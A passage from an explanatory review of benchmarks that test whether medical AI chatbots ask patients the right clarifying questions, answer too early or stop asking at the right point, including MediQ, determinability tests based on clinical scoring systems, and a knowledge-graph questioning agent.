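Researchers disagree about how to score such replies. When a missing fact determines whether a case is an emergency, HealthBench's guidance accepts either a question or an outline of the relevant possibilities, as You and colleagues point out. *AbstentionBench* (2025), which tests whether models hold back when they can't properly answer, also accepts either. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) marks a reply that does both as having asked and answered. *PatientAgentBench* (2026) is stricter, giving triage credit only for questions the model asks before it acts, not for red-flag warnings it gives afterwards. Under CARE-Bench's rules, the dizziness reply would probably count as self-care. A model can therefore score much higher on one benchmark than on another for the same replies.

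*A Small Model Asks Better* (He, Popa and Danilevsky, 2026) sets a limit on how many cases a conditional answer should cover when a question is ambiguous, in fields such as finance and technical support. If the question has two or three possible meanings, the assistant answers each one briefly and asks which the user meant. If there are four to eight, it lists them without answers, and if there are more, it asks an open question. These cut-offs are a design choice from outside medicine, but the dizziness reply, with its dozen emergency signs and its list of causes, would be well past the limit of three.

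Under a principle in *ClinAlign* (2026), which trains models on clinicians' preferences, a model that can't rule out a serious cause should give ordered steps: stop anything unsafe, avoid further harm, watch the symptoms, and know when and where to get care. A conditional answer in that form would be easier to follow than ChatGPT's. Google has tested another approach, a page layout that separates answers from questions.

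Hua and colleagues include brief precautions in their own ideal reply to the dizzy user, so they don't object to every warning. Their benchmark supports a narrower criticism, that models seldom focus on asking a question when the right care depends on the answer. It can't show that mixed replies harm people, because no patient read them. Nobody measured how many patients would stop after the advice to sip water, notice the stroke warning, or answer the questions at the end. If few people give up on long replies, the mixed reply may well be safer.

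A better test of interim advice is whether it would be right whatever the person says later. Suggesting paracetamol in the headache example passes because it suited both groups of patients. Telling a dizzy person to sit down and not drive also passes, but telling them to eat something fails because a person having a stroke may be unable to swallow safely.

*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, a companion study by Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026), shows the danger more clearly. The researchers told ChatGPT that they were throwing up and that it was "maybe food poisning". It recommended fluids, bland food and rest, then listed seven reasons to seek urgent care, and asked its questions last. A patient with diabetes who had skipped their insulin because they weren't eating could be developing diabetic ketoacidosis, which needs urgent treatment, and the advice to rest at home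 could delay it. The last of the seven warnings did cover such patients, under "significant underlying medical conditions". But a vomiting patient would have to read that far and recognise that the phrase included what they call a "sugar problem".

The companion study also tested whether an instruction could make models ask questions before giving advice. The researchers gave three models four cases that opened with a vague message such as "leg sore maybe pulled it". Without an instruction, 9 of the 12 first replies gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. When the models were told to begin with the few questions most likely to change the urgency, none of the first replies gave home-care advice, although several still named emergency signs. Hua and colleagues don't treat all nine earlier replies as unsafe, because they accept that limited interim guidance can be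 reasonable.

Asking first didn't ensure that the models asked about the right thing. With the instruction, only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient about major medical conditions in its first reply, and none asked specifically about diabetes or insulin. The researchers then replaced the script with a simulated patient who answered only what the model asked, until a planned message revealed that the patient had skipped insulin. Before that message, diabetes came up in one of three conversations without the instruction and in none of the three with it.

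## MediQ and later tests of which questions models ask

Judging the questions themselves, which CARE-Bench can't do, requires a patient who reveals only what the model asks about. *MediQ* (Li, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark with such a patient and found that giving language models the option of asking questions made their answers less accurate on average.

### How MediQ works

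A medical exam question usually describes a patient in a full paragraph and then offers several answers to choose from. Li and colleagues took about 1,270 of these from MedQA, the exam collection that the Oxford researchers also used, and 140 dermatology cases from a second collection. Each test runs as follows:

1. The researchers cut the case down to the patient's age, gender and main complaint. In one case, all that remains is a 40-year-old woman who has trouble falling asleep, a poor appetite and little energy.
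2. A simulated patient keeps the rest of the case as a list of separate facts, for example that the woman feels hopeless and takes no medicines.
3. The model under test sees the opening facts, the exam question (here, which of four drugs would treat her best) and the possible answers. It then either picks an answer or asks the patient one specific question.
4. The simulated patient replies with up to two facts from the list, or says that it can't answer.
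5. The model chooses again between asking and answering, and the conversation ends when it picks an answer.

The main score is the share of cases the model gets right. Li and colleagues also counted how many questions the model asked, since a model that needs three is more useful than one that needs twelve.

The list of facts makes the simulated patient invent less. When GPT-3.5 played the patient, 89.1% of its statements matched the case with the list, but only 55.9% did without it. Without the list, one patient who took no medicines reported having started insulin the week before. Even with the list, a simulated patient that recites the relevant fact when asked is much easier to question than the people in the Oxford trial.

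### Why the option to ask lowered accuracy

The main experiments used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two sizes of Llama 3. These models are now outdated, so we can infer little about current chatbots from their scores. When Li and colleagues didn't mention asking questions, the models always answered immediately. The researchers then told them to pick an answer if they were confident and otherwise to ask one question. With this instruction, accuracy was on average 11.3% lower, in relative terms, than when the models answered from the same opening facts alone.

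The table shows the percentage of correct answers for two of the models. The third column of scores comes from a method that Li and colleagues designed to recover the loss.

| Model and cases | Opening facts, no questions | Option to ask | Option to ask, with confidence ratings | All facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, MedQA | 45.6 | 42.2 | 50.2 | 55.8 |
| GPT-3.5, dermatology | 53.6 | 45.0 | 59.3 | 82.1 |
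| Llama 3 70B, MedQA | 58.5 | 55.1 | 60.9 | 84.7 |
| Llama 3 70B, dermatology | 60.7 | 62.1 | 72.1 | 82.1 |

GPT-4, the strongest model tested, was an exception to the average result. It did better on both sets of cases when it could ask questions than when it could not, and Llama 3 70B gained slightly on dermatology. Larger models also asked more questions than smaller ones from the same developer, although each model asked no questions in most cases.

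Li and colleagues examined GPT-3.5's conversations about the MedQA cases to find out what had gone wrong. Many of its questions had no answer in the patient's file, and it often asked them again despite an instruction not to repeat itself. Deleting either the unanswerable questions or the repeated ones raised accuracy by 2 percentage points. Deleting the repeats and rewriting the conversation as an ordinary paragraph raised accuracy by 5.7 points, to 2.3 points above the score without any questions. GPT-3.5 had therefore obtained useful facts but used them badly when they were scattered through a dialogue.

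Part of this problem comes from the test. A real patient can usually say whether they have had a symptom before, but MediQ's simulated patient can answer only from the details the exam writer included. A sensible question can therefore get a useless reply, which then clutters the conversation.

The recovery method used a separate step to decide whether to ask or answer. Before each turn, the model rated its confidence three times on a five-point scale, giving a one-sentence reason each time. It could answer only if the average rating passed a threshold. Li and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 was 22.3% more accurate with this method than when it simply had the option to ask, again in relative terms (the MedQA scores in the table imply 19%). They tried several thresholds and reported the best result, which probably overstates the method's benefit a little.

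Writing down a reason seems to have improved the questions more than their timing. In one example, the model noted that the patient hadn't mentioned any history of liver disease, and then asked about yellowing skin, abdominal pain and dark urine. But for some models, the method left most of the gap between their scores with only the opening facts and with the full case. On MedQA, that gap was 26.2 points for Llama 3 70B, and the method gained it only 2.4. When the researchers set the same number of questions for every patient, accuracy eventually fell as that number grew.

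MediQ's separate steps also let other researchers change one part at a time. *ALFA* (2025), which trains models to ask better clinical questions, uses Llama 3.1 8B to decide when to ask and what to answer. It changes only the model that writes the questions, so any difference in accuracy should come from the questions.

### Right answers without the facts

MediQ's score depends on the final answer, which a model can often get right without learning anything more about the patient. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens by giving Qwen3-30B, an open-weight model, only the opening facts of the MediQ cases and not letting it ask questions.

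| MediQ cases | Accuracy with opening facts only | Accuracy with all facts |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatology | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| MedQA, development set | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| MedQA, test set | 0.58 | 0.86 |

A model that asks nothing can therefore score between two thirds and three quarters as high as one given all the patient's information. The opening facts help because a person's age and main complaint make some illnesses much more likely than others. The list of answers also helps. In Li and colleagues' experiments, Llama 3 70B got 46.3% of the MedQA questions right with no patient information, compared with the 25% expected from picking at random among four options. Someone who types a question into a chatbot doesn't provide a list of options that includes the right answer.

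This makes the scores hard to interpret. On the MedQA test set, only 28 of Qwen3-30B's 86 points depend on facts beyond the opening ones. Suppose one model scores 65% by guessing, while another would score 50% by guessing but reaches 65% by asking good questions. Their scores are equal, but only the second model would find out that a patient takes apixaban. Guessing also works less well for patients in unusual situations, who are harmed most by missing context.

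### An objective standard for what to ask

Huang and colleagues wanted to grade the questions directly, so they built problems in which the necessary facts are known in advance. To simplify the headache example, suppose that ibuprofen is the better drug unless the patient takes blood thinners, has kidney disease or is pregnant, in which case they should take paracetamol. The choice then depends on three facts, and learning two of them isn't always enough, because the third could still rule ibuprofen out.

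These three facts form what Huang and colleagues call a minimal sufficient set, the smallest group of facts that settles the answer whatever those facts turn out to be. A patient may need fewer questions. Someone who says they take blood thinners should get paracetamol after that one question, but a chatbot can recommend ibuprofen safely only after asking about all three facts.

The researchers controlled for lucky guesses in two ways. First, they gave the same opening facts several possible endings. In the headache example, two people would send the same opening message, but one would take apixaban and the other would have no reason to avoid ibuprofen. A model that always recommends ibuprofen would be wrong for the person taking apixaban. Second, in the logic, maths and gene tasks, they recorded final sufficiency, meaning whether the model had gathered enough facts to settle the answer,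 regardless of the answer it gave.

An earlier benchmark, *QuestBench*, used the same approach for problems with one missing fact. Models did very well on its school maths problems but chose the right question only 40–50% of the time in logic and planning. Models that could solve a complete problem could not always identify the missing fact in an incomplete one. Huang and colleagues extended the idea to as many as four missing facts. Their 5,251 problems cover maths, logic, gene regulation, medicine and the game Twenty Questions.

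The models nearly always noticed that something was missing, judging only 0.6% of the incomplete logic puzzles to be complete. But they underestimated how many facts they needed. When two were missing, they guessed too few more than four times as often as too many. When the researchers asked them to name the missing facts in advance, no model named exactly the right ones in more than 40% of puzzles with two missing facts, or 20% of those with three. Telling the models how many facts were missing helped only a little.

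The next table covers logic puzzles with three missing facts. The models could ask one question per turn. The replies were truthful but revealed as little as possible, so they were less helpful than a cooperative patient's would be.

| Model | Gathered enough facts | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.5% | 97.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 85.8% | 93.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 40.5% | 67.5% |
| Qwen3-30B | 27.5% | 61.8% |

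Each of these puzzles has a yes-or-no answer. If Qwen3-30B had solved every puzzle for which it had enough facts and guessed at random on the rest, it would have scored about 64%, close to its actual 61.8%. Someone who saw only its actual score might think it usually found the facts it needed, but it did so in little more than a quarter of the puzzles.

Stopping too early was a more serious fault than asking a poor first question, which did little harm if the model kept asking. For 12 of 14 models, conversations in which only the second question was useful ended with enough facts almost as often as those with a useful first question, with a difference of at most 5 percentage points.

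### Which questions, and in what order

For the medical part of the test, Huang and colleagues turned 59 diagnostic procedures from clinical textbooks and guidelines into decision trees. They hid the last one to four facts on the path to a recommendation and let the model ask for them. As the number of hidden facts rose from one to four, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 79.3% to 69.6% and Gemini 3 Flash's from 86.6% to 79.3%. With four facts hidden, GPT-5 asked for an average of 80.7% of the ones it needed.

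Gemini 3 Flash did much worse than GPT-5 at the logic puzzles but better at the medical problems, so a developer can't assume that a model that finds the missing facts in a puzzle will also take a good medical history. The medical results don't include final sufficiency, so lucky guesses can inflate them more easily than the logic results.

Models also gave more accurate recommendations when they asked questions in the right order, even among conversations in which they eventually obtained every necessary fact. For a patient with pelvic pain, for example, whether the pain is acute or chronic determines which examination should come next. Asking for more of the necessary facts had the largest effect on accuracy, and asking in the right order generally had the second largest.

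These problems are more like a clinic visit than a conversation at home. One of the facts in the pelvic pain case is the result of a laparoscopy, an operation to look inside the abdomen with a camera, and a chatbot can't get that by asking. The test also counts every question equally, whether it requires a blood test or just asks someone's age. And a language model matched each question to a fact in the file. When the researchers checked 200 of its replies, 7% were clearly wrong. In one, it answered a question about the type of hair loss with how long the hair loss had lasted.

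### Models that answer when told to wait

A model can also answer too early even when it doesn't have to think of questions. In *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) divided 1,035 exam cases into pieces, such as the patient's background, symptoms and test results, and showed them to 11 models one piece at a time. After each piece, the model could wait, answer or change an earlier answer, but couldn't ask for anything.

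The researchers compared two versions of the same cases. One version began with the diagnostic question and the possible answers, and instructed the model to wait if it didn't have enough information. The other gave the question only after all the facts. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the MedQA cases. Med42 and MedGemma are models built for medicine.

| Model | All facts at once | Question first: first answer | Question first: final answer | Question last | Never answered (question first) |
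|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 95.5 | 76.5 | 94.8 | 95.0 | 0.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94.1 | 87.7 | 93.2 | 91.2 | 21.7 |
| MedGemma 27B | 78.3 | 73.1 | 76.4 | 75.6 | 50.3 |
| Med42 70B | 86.3 | 38.5 | 68.3 | 79.0 | 0.0 |

Some models answered before they had seen any clinical facts. Across all cases, Med42 70B did so 99.9% of the time, compared with 5.9% for GPT-5-mini and 3.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5-mini still gave more than half of its first answers within the first two turns.

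GPT-5-mini later corrected most of its early mistakes. On the MedQA cases, it changed a wrong answer to a right one in 20.0% of cases and a right answer to a wrong one in 1.7%. Its final answers were about as accurate as when it saw the question last, but a patient could act on the first answer or leave before the model corrects it. Med42 70B's final answers were still 10.7 points less accurate than when it saw the question last.

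Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MedGemma 27B waited longer and gave better first answers relative to their own best scores, but they often gave no answer even after seeing all the information. The percentages appear to cover only the cases that a model answered, because MedGemma 27B couldn't otherwise have scored 76.4% while leaving half the cases unanswered. Answering too early and failing to answer with all the information both come from misjudging whether the information is sufficient. Other benchmarks test this judgment directly.

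Fang and colleagues use the word "lure" for information that prompts a model to answer too soon, and their main example is laboratory results. They took cases with ten turns and moved the lab results to the second, fifth or tenth. GPT-5-mini gave its first answer on the turn with the lab results in 75.0% of cases when that was the second turn, 13.9% when it was the fifth and 8.3% when it was the tenth. Some of this drop is unavoidable, because when the results came later, GPT-5-mini had often answered before seeing them.

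The lure changed the timing of GPT-5-mini's first answers much more than their accuracy, which was 76.8% with early lab results, 77.6% with middle ones and 77.1% with late ones. Fang and colleagues also warn that accuracy can drop by up to 23.3%, and that holding back such information can prevent this. That number matches the gap in accuracy between Claude Sonnet 4.6's first answers when the question came first (69.1%) and its answers when the question came last (92.4%). The lab results came late in both cases, so the gap reflects the position of the question, not the position of the lab results.

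Developers can't easily apply the question-last result, because people usually open a conversation with their question. Fang and colleagues describe it as a way to study the models, not as a product design. But a chatbot could gather facts before it considers a diagnosis. Lab results need particular care in products such as ChatGPT Health, where a connected record can supply them before the patient has described any symptoms.

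### Does it help to say "ask me questions first"?

Bobby Dubois, a physician, recommends telling chatbots to ask questions before they answer. In *I Invented a Headache to Test AI. Here's What I Found*, Dubois describes telling ChatGPT about two made-up problems, hand pain after a blow from a sledgehammer and a severe headache. It replied with lists and never asked how old the patient was or how the problem had started. When Dubois told it to "ask me all the questions you need" before responding, it stopped giving generic answers and began to collect the sort of information a clinician would want.

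This is an anecdote about two invented complaints, and Dubois doesn't report how many times the instruction worked or whether the final advice was correct. Still, the MediQ result doesn't contradict the anecdote, because the instructions differ. Li and colleagues told models to ask only if they weren't confident, which left the decision to models that were bad at making it. Dubois's instruction removes that decision, at least for the first reply.

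The CARE-Bench team found better evidence that such instructions change behaviour. Its firm instruction to begin with questions had a clearer effect than the milder one in CARE-Bench itself. Wording also mattered in tests by Huang and colleagues, where models gathered enough facts less often without a reminder that the information might be insufficient.

Telling a model to ask questions is much less likely to make it ask the right ones. Telling it to ask "all the questions you need" relies on the model to know what it needs, and models tend to underestimate that. The CARE-Bench team's firm instruction didn't lead any model to ask the vomiting patient about diabetes. GPT-4's gain on MediQ and GPT-5's results on the logic puzzles suggest that stronger models may benefit more, but none of these tests compared the advice that real patients received with and without the instruction.

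Dubois's wording can also lead the chatbot to send all its questions at once. In the logic and gene problems, models often got more of the facts they needed when they spread the same number of questions over several turns, since one reply can help determine what to ask next. Someone using the instruction could therefore request a few questions at a time and, before accepting any advice, ask whether another fact could change it. It also helps to mention all current medicines and the exact timing of the symptoms, in case the chatbot never asks.

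In an emergency, a chatbot that took the instruction's "before you respond" literally would withhold urgent advice while it asked questions. A safer instruction tells the chatbot to ask questions first unless the symptoms already call for urgent help.

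## Tests of when a model has enough information to answer

A chatbot instructed to ask questions first, except in emergencies, must still decide when to stop. It can answer safely only when the case is determinable, meaning that no missing fact could change the advice. Any questions after that point waste the person's time. *When to Stop Asking* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) defines determinability exactly, based on medical scoring systems.

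### Two patients with an irregular heartbeat

Atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, can cause strokes. Doctors use scoring systems to decide which patients need a blood thinner such as apixaban. One system, CHADS₂, gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and two points for an earlier stroke or "mini-stroke". A total of two or more means a high risk of stroke.

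Suppose a 65-year-old patient has had a stroke, and the chatbot has no information about heart failure, blood pressure or diabetes. Three of the five facts are missing, but the stroke alone is worth two points, so the patient is at high risk whatever the other answers are.

Suppose a 68-year-old has high blood pressure but no heart failure or diabetes, and the chatbot doesn't know whether they have had a stroke. Only one fact is missing, but the answer depends on it, because the score is 1 without a stroke and 3 with one.

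If S_min and S_max are the lowest and highest totals that the known facts allow, and T is the threshold, then a case is determinable when:

**S_min ≥ T or S_max < T**

The first patient's total is between 2 and 5, so it always reaches the threshold of 2, but the second patient's total is between 1 and 3 and might fall short.

Whether a model has enough information also depends on the decision. If someone reports a sudden, severe headache and a stiff neck, that is enough information to advise calling an ambulance but not enough for a diagnosis. A chatbot that keeps asking until it can make a diagnosis will ask this person too many questions.

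### Benchmarks that remove facts

*ClinDet-Bench* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) was an earlier test of this judgement. A physician wrote 94 cases based on 16 scoring systems, starting with complete cases and then removing facts. For each patient, eight models had to say whether a criterion was met, not met, or impossible to determine. The researchers tested each model only on scoring systems it had explained correctly, so its mistakes probably didn't come from ignorance of the rules.

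When the cases were complete, the models were right 93% to 100% of the time. When facts were missing but the remaining facts settled the answer, they were right 80% to 100% of the time. They did much worse when the missing facts could change the answer, with scores from 11% for GPT-5.2 to 64% for Llama 4 Maverick. Telling GPT-5.2 to think step by step raised its score on these cases to 57%.

Models made two kinds of error: answering without enough information, and declining to answer when they had enough. In one case, a newborn scored 7 on the four known parts of the Apgar score, a check of a baby's condition at birth. Seven is already in the normal range, and the fifth part, muscle tone, couldn't lower the score. GPT-5.2 responded that the answer couldn't be determined because muscle tone was missing.

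In another case, a man had acute pancreatitis, an inflammation of the pancreas. Four of the eight items in a severity score were normal and the other four were missing. Three abnormal results would make the case severe. Gemini 3 Pro recognised this but concluded that the case wasn't severe because the known results were normal.

Gemini's conclusion might be a reasonable bet, and determinability is a stricter standard than the value-of-asking formula, which gives unlikely possibilities less weight. But the missing items were blood tests, and the man was already in hospital, so checking would have been easy. Gemini filled the gaps with plausible values, a mistake that accounted for 102 of the 125 errors the models made when told to think step by step.

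The researchers also tried a prompt that urged the models to abstain if unsure and claimed that the user would go to prison for mistakes. Llama 4 Maverick's score rose from 64% to 86% on the cases it should have left open, but fell from 81% to 62% on the incomplete cases it could have answered. It became more cautious overall but no better at telling the two kinds of case apart. Gemini 3 Pro improved from 43% to 67% on the cases it should have left open and still got all the answerable ones right.

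In *When to Stop Asking*, the same team points out a flaw in this design. The researchers made cases undeterminable by removing facts, so those cases tended to contain less information than the determinable ones. A model could do well by responding to the amount of information, without checking whether the missing facts mattered. The same objection applies to any benchmark that makes a case unanswerable just by deleting facts. CARE-Bench has a related weakness, since a program that only counted the patient's messages would do fairly well on it.

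### More information or enough information?

Watanabe and colleagues designed the new test so that a model could not use the amount of information in a case to judge whether it was determinable. They built 120 pairs of cases from 15 scoring systems. Each pair had one determinable and one undeterminable case, with the same number of missing facts and similar lengths. The model had to say which case contained enough information, so guessing would give an error rate of 50%.

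The researchers then added one relevant fact to one case or the other, chosen so that it didn't change whether either case could be answered. In one pair, patient A is 80 and has heart failure but not diabetes, which is enough for a CHADS₂ score of at least 2. Patient B has high blood pressure but neither heart failure nor diabetes, so B's age and stroke history could still decide the answer. Telling the model that B is 68 gives it more facts about B than about A, but B's stroke history could still change the result. A model that judges by the number of facts will now be more likely to wrongly choose B as the case with enough information.

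The researchers also added irrelevant sentences to see whether length alone had the same effect. They used three amounts of irrelevant text, which made nine versions of each pair and 1,080 pairs in all. The table shows error rates for the original pairs and those with an added relevant fact, first with the model's reasoning turned off and then with it at the highest setting tested. The last column is the difference between the two columns before it, and measures how strongly the added fact drew models towards the case that contained it.

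| Model | Original pairs | Fact added to determinable case | Fact added to undeterminable case | Pull of the added fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 34.2% → 1.7% | 23.3% → 1.7% | 52.5% → 5.0% | 29 → 3 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42.5% → 12.5% | 35.8% → 4.2% | 52.5% → 23.3% | 17 → 19 points |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 34.2% → 10.0% | 22.5% → 5.0% | 49.2% → 24.2% | 27 → 19 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37.5% → 16.7% | 35.0% → 10.0% | 43.3% → 23.3% | 8 → 13 points |
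| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 37.5% → 20.0% | 36.7% → 10.8% | 50.8% → 29.2% | 14 → 18 points |

Every model favoured the case with the extra fact, which Watanabe and colleagues call factor coverage bias. Without reasoning, three of the five did slightly worse than guessing when the fact was in the undeterminable case. Reasoning made all the models more accurate, but it reduced the bias in only two of them. The encouraging exception was GPT-5.5 with full reasoning, which made two errors when the fact was in the determinable case and six when it was in the undeterminable one, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

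When reasoning was off, irrelevant text, such as a sentence about a mother's osteoarthritis, tended to have the opposite effect and make a case look less complete. Qwen3.5-9B was wrong 61.7% of the time when the irrelevant sentence was in the determinable case, but 27.5% when it was in the other case. Reasoning removed most of this effect. So the models weren't simply choosing the longer case, and deleting irrelevant text from a conversation wouldn't correct the bias towards relevant facts.

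The cases are artificial and have explicit thresholds, and a forced choice between two patients is unlike a consultation. The prompt named the scoring system without listing its rules, so some errors may come from incorrect recall of the rules, although that wouldn't easily explain why adding one fact shifted the choices so consistently. Nobody has tested whether the bias makes a model stop asking questions too early in a real conversation. If it does, a person who describes their headache in detail but doesn't mention taking apixaban could be at more risk than someone who writes one vague line, because the detailed message looks complete.

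Some developers build in a rule for how much information the system must collect. *A multi-agent large language model (LLM) platform for structured medical anamnesis* describes a chatbot that takes a patient's history before an appointment and stops only when it has filled every required field. The rule prevents the chatbot from finishing too early, but also prevents it from skipping questions whose answers no longer matter. The rule makes more sense for taking a history than for giving advice, because the doctor who reads the history may use it for several decisions.

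### Decide, ask or defer

In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) gave models a choice closer to the one a chatbot faces. They made 200 test cases from 50 synthetic patients in a public dataset by revealing 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of each patient's recorded facts. The model received these facts and a list of possible diagnoses. It could choose a diagnosis, ask for more information, or defer to a clinician. It was not told whether any facts were hidden, or how many.

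If the model asked, it received a list of questions about the hidden facts and picked one. The answer came from the patient's record, and the model then had to diagnose or defer. The table shows how three models first responded across the 200 cases. The last column covers only the 50 cases in which the model already had every recorded fact.

| Model | Diagnosed | Asked | Deferred | Asked when nothing was hidden |
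|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.5% | 65.0% | 16.5% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 65.0% | 33.5% | 1.5% | 6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 53.5% | 21.0% | 25.5% | 2% |

The three models did not all choose the same action in 137 of the 200 cases. They can't all have been right in these cases, but the dataset has no correct answers for when to ask or defer, so the study can't show which model judged best. Asking when nothing was hidden isn't clearly a mistake either, since a patient's full record may not settle the diagnosis. GPT-5.6 Terra also ran with its reasoning turned off, while the other two used their default settings, so the comparison isn't quite fair.

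Yang and Wu examined the resulting errors only for Qwen. They compared its results with those from a second run, in which it was given the same cases but could only diagnose or abstain. The counts below follow from their published figures.

| Qwen's final result | Could diagnose or abstain | Could diagnose, ask or defer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 105 | 78 |
| Wrong diagnosis, nothing hidden at the start | 9 | 2 |
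| Wrong diagnosis, some facts hidden at the start | 23 | 28 |
| No diagnosis | 63 | 92 |

The option to ask reduced correct diagnoses by 27 and wrong ones by only 2. Wrong diagnoses fell when Qwen had all the facts, but half of those cases ended with Qwen asking for information that didn't exist. When facts were hidden, which is when asking ought to help, wrong diagnoses rose slightly. These numbers are small, and Qwen might have done better if it could have asked more than one question per case.

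Qwen's choice of question also made little difference to the accuracy of its diagnoses. In the 105 cases where it asked a question and facts were available, Yang and Wu compared the effect of the fact it requested with that of a randomly chosen one. Qwen made a diagnosis in 67.6% of cases after the requested fact and 57.1% after a random one, which is borderline evidence that its questions made it more likely to make a diagnosis. Of the diagnoses it made, 64.8% were correct after requested facts and 66.7% after random ones.

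### The "80% failure" in listing possible diagnoses

When the facts don't yet determine a diagnosis, a doctor keeps a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could explain them. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, JAMA Network Open, 2026) tested this skill by giving 21 models 29 cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. The models received each case in stages and answered questions about possible diagnoses, tests to order, the final diagnosis and treatment.

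The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is a chatbot your doctor?* reported that the models "got it wrong 80% of the time". That figure depends heavily on the scoring rule. Each question required every correct option from a list. Medical students compared each model's written answer with the official options and gave full credit only if it included all the correct options and no wrong ones. By this standard, failure rates for the differential diagnosis often exceeded 80%.

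A model can fail by this rule and still get most of the list right. Suppose a question has ten options and a model judges each one correctly 85% of the time, independently of the others. It will get all ten right only about 20% of the time, so it will fail about 80% of the time. Something similar seems to have happened in the study, because average accuracy over all the questions was between 81% and 90%, and differential diagnosis was only about 21 percentage points below final diagnosis in the statistical analysis.

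The gap in performance between the early and late stages is still informative. According to Mass General Brigham, the hospital group behind the study, all the models reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when they had all the relevant information. The models were also consistently weak at choosing tests, the closest they came to asking for missing facts. Grading only the final diagnosis would have hidden both problems.

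Rao and colleagues conclude that language models "collapse prematurely" onto single answers. The failure rate doesn't establish this, because a list with one condition too many counts as a failure, just as a list with one too few does. The researchers also turned off optional reasoning settings, which made a large difference in the test of determinability, and they didn't compare the models with doctors. The newest models in the study, such as Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro, are about a year old.

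### What it costs to ask too much

If a chatbot asks too many questions, people may leave before getting any advice. *Utilization of Self-Diagnosis Health Chatbots in Real-World Settings* analyses 47,684 consultations with DoctorBot, a chatbot that predates modern language models. Users abandoned 35.6% of them, and more than half of those users left within the first five rounds. But the risk of leaving was highest at the start, so many people left before a long list of questions could have tired them, and some were probably just trying the chatbot out.

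The burden also differs between patients. In *Integrating AI-based triage in primary care*, a study of Swedish healthcare staff, a psychologist said that a long online questionnaire "can even scare people away". Staff thought the questionnaire was hardest for patients with weaker writing or digital skills. A nurse described people who typed only that their child had spots or a fever. These patients may be the most likely both to leave out something important and to give up when a chatbot asks about it.

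Other evidence suggests that people often accept questions or want more of them. In a pilot of *CLARITY* (2025), an assistant on a telehealth platform, 31% of users said it had asked too few questions. *Is That Clear?* (2026), a study of chatbot use outside medicine, found that people who answered clarifying questions felt better understood and more satisfied. They didn't find the final response significantly more or less demanding to evaluate, but this is weak evidence about the effort of answering the questions. In Google's study, Sayres and colleagues found that people were more likely to end the conversation early with the chatbot that asked less.

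Several benchmarks measure part of the cost:

- *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026), which isn't about medicine, charges models for the length of the exchange and records how often the test has to force a final answer.
- *The Dialogue That Heals* (2025) examines when a model playing a doctor ends the conversation, as well as what it asks.
- *Doctorina MedBench* (2026) doesn't penalise long conversations if the extra questions were clinically justified.

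The penalty in the first of these mainly reflects how much text the assistant produces, but the burden a question places on a patient depends little on its length. "Are you pregnant?" is three words, but the patient may not want a technology company to have the answer.

Penalising every question would also be a mistake. In *TeleMedBench*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) simulated online consultations and found that models that asked more questions tended to make better decisions about care. Those models also made more misleading or potentially harmful statements, but Zhu and colleagues warn that this may be because longer replies contain more medical claims, not because of the questions themselves.

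Delay in an emergency is harder to test with simulated patients because they don't usually get sicker while the model is asking questions. They also don't lose interest and leave. *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint* warns that studies limited to completed conversations miss the people who stop, and recommends reporting completion rates and how long urgent information takes to reach a clinician.

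None of these benchmarks appears to measure needless disclosure. Researchers could use determinability to measure it, at least in cases with clear rules. They could count how many questions a model asks after the known facts have settled the advice, and how many of those concern sensitive matters such as pregnancy or mental health. In the CHADS₂ example, any question about diabetes after the patient has mentioned a stroke would count as unnecessary for judging stroke risk, although a doctor might still need the answer for another reason.

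## The Ambiguity Mitigation Agent: choosing questions by elimination

Language models are unreliable at deciding what to ask a patient and when to stop, so Abbasian and colleagues gave both decisions to a fixed program. Their Ambiguity Mitigation Agent sits between the user and an ordinary chatbot. It looks up the possible answers to a query, asks the user yes-or-no questions to rule some out, and passes the results to the chatbot, which writes the reply.

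In the main test, five chatbots that answered immediately put the exact diagnosis among their top five in 2% to 16% of cases. With the agent, they did so in about 91%. That gap overstates what the questions achieved, partly because of how the test scored the names of diagnoses. The test also didn't include a chatbot that was free to ask its own questions.

### From a message to a question

A knowledge graph represents things as points and the relations between them as links. The agent's diagnosis graph contains 129,815 diagnoses and 340,842 symptoms and other findings from the UMLS, a collection of medical vocabularies maintained by the US National Library of Medicine. A link between a diagnosis and a symptom means that people with that diagnosis can have that symptom.

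The agent works through a message as follows:

1. GPT-5.5 picks out the symptoms in the message, and the program looks them up in the graph. It ignores any it can't find.
2. The program retrieves up to eight diagnoses linked to those symptoms. If it found two or more symptoms, a diagnosis must match at least two of them. GPT-5.5 can suggest up to three extra search terms, but only at this stage.
3. The program gives every diagnosis on the list the same weight, then chooses the symptom that it expects to narrow the list most.
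4. GPT-5.5 turns that symptom into a yes-or-no question of under 15 words. It can choose the wording but not the symptom.
5. If the patient says yes, the program deletes every diagnosis that has no link to the symptom. If the patient says no, it deletes every diagnosis that has one.

The program then returns to step 3 unless one diagnosis holds more than 95% of the weight, no remaining question would narrow the list, or it has already asked five questions. Since all the diagnoses start with equal weight, two remaining diagnoses would have 50% each, so the 95% rule applies only when one is left.

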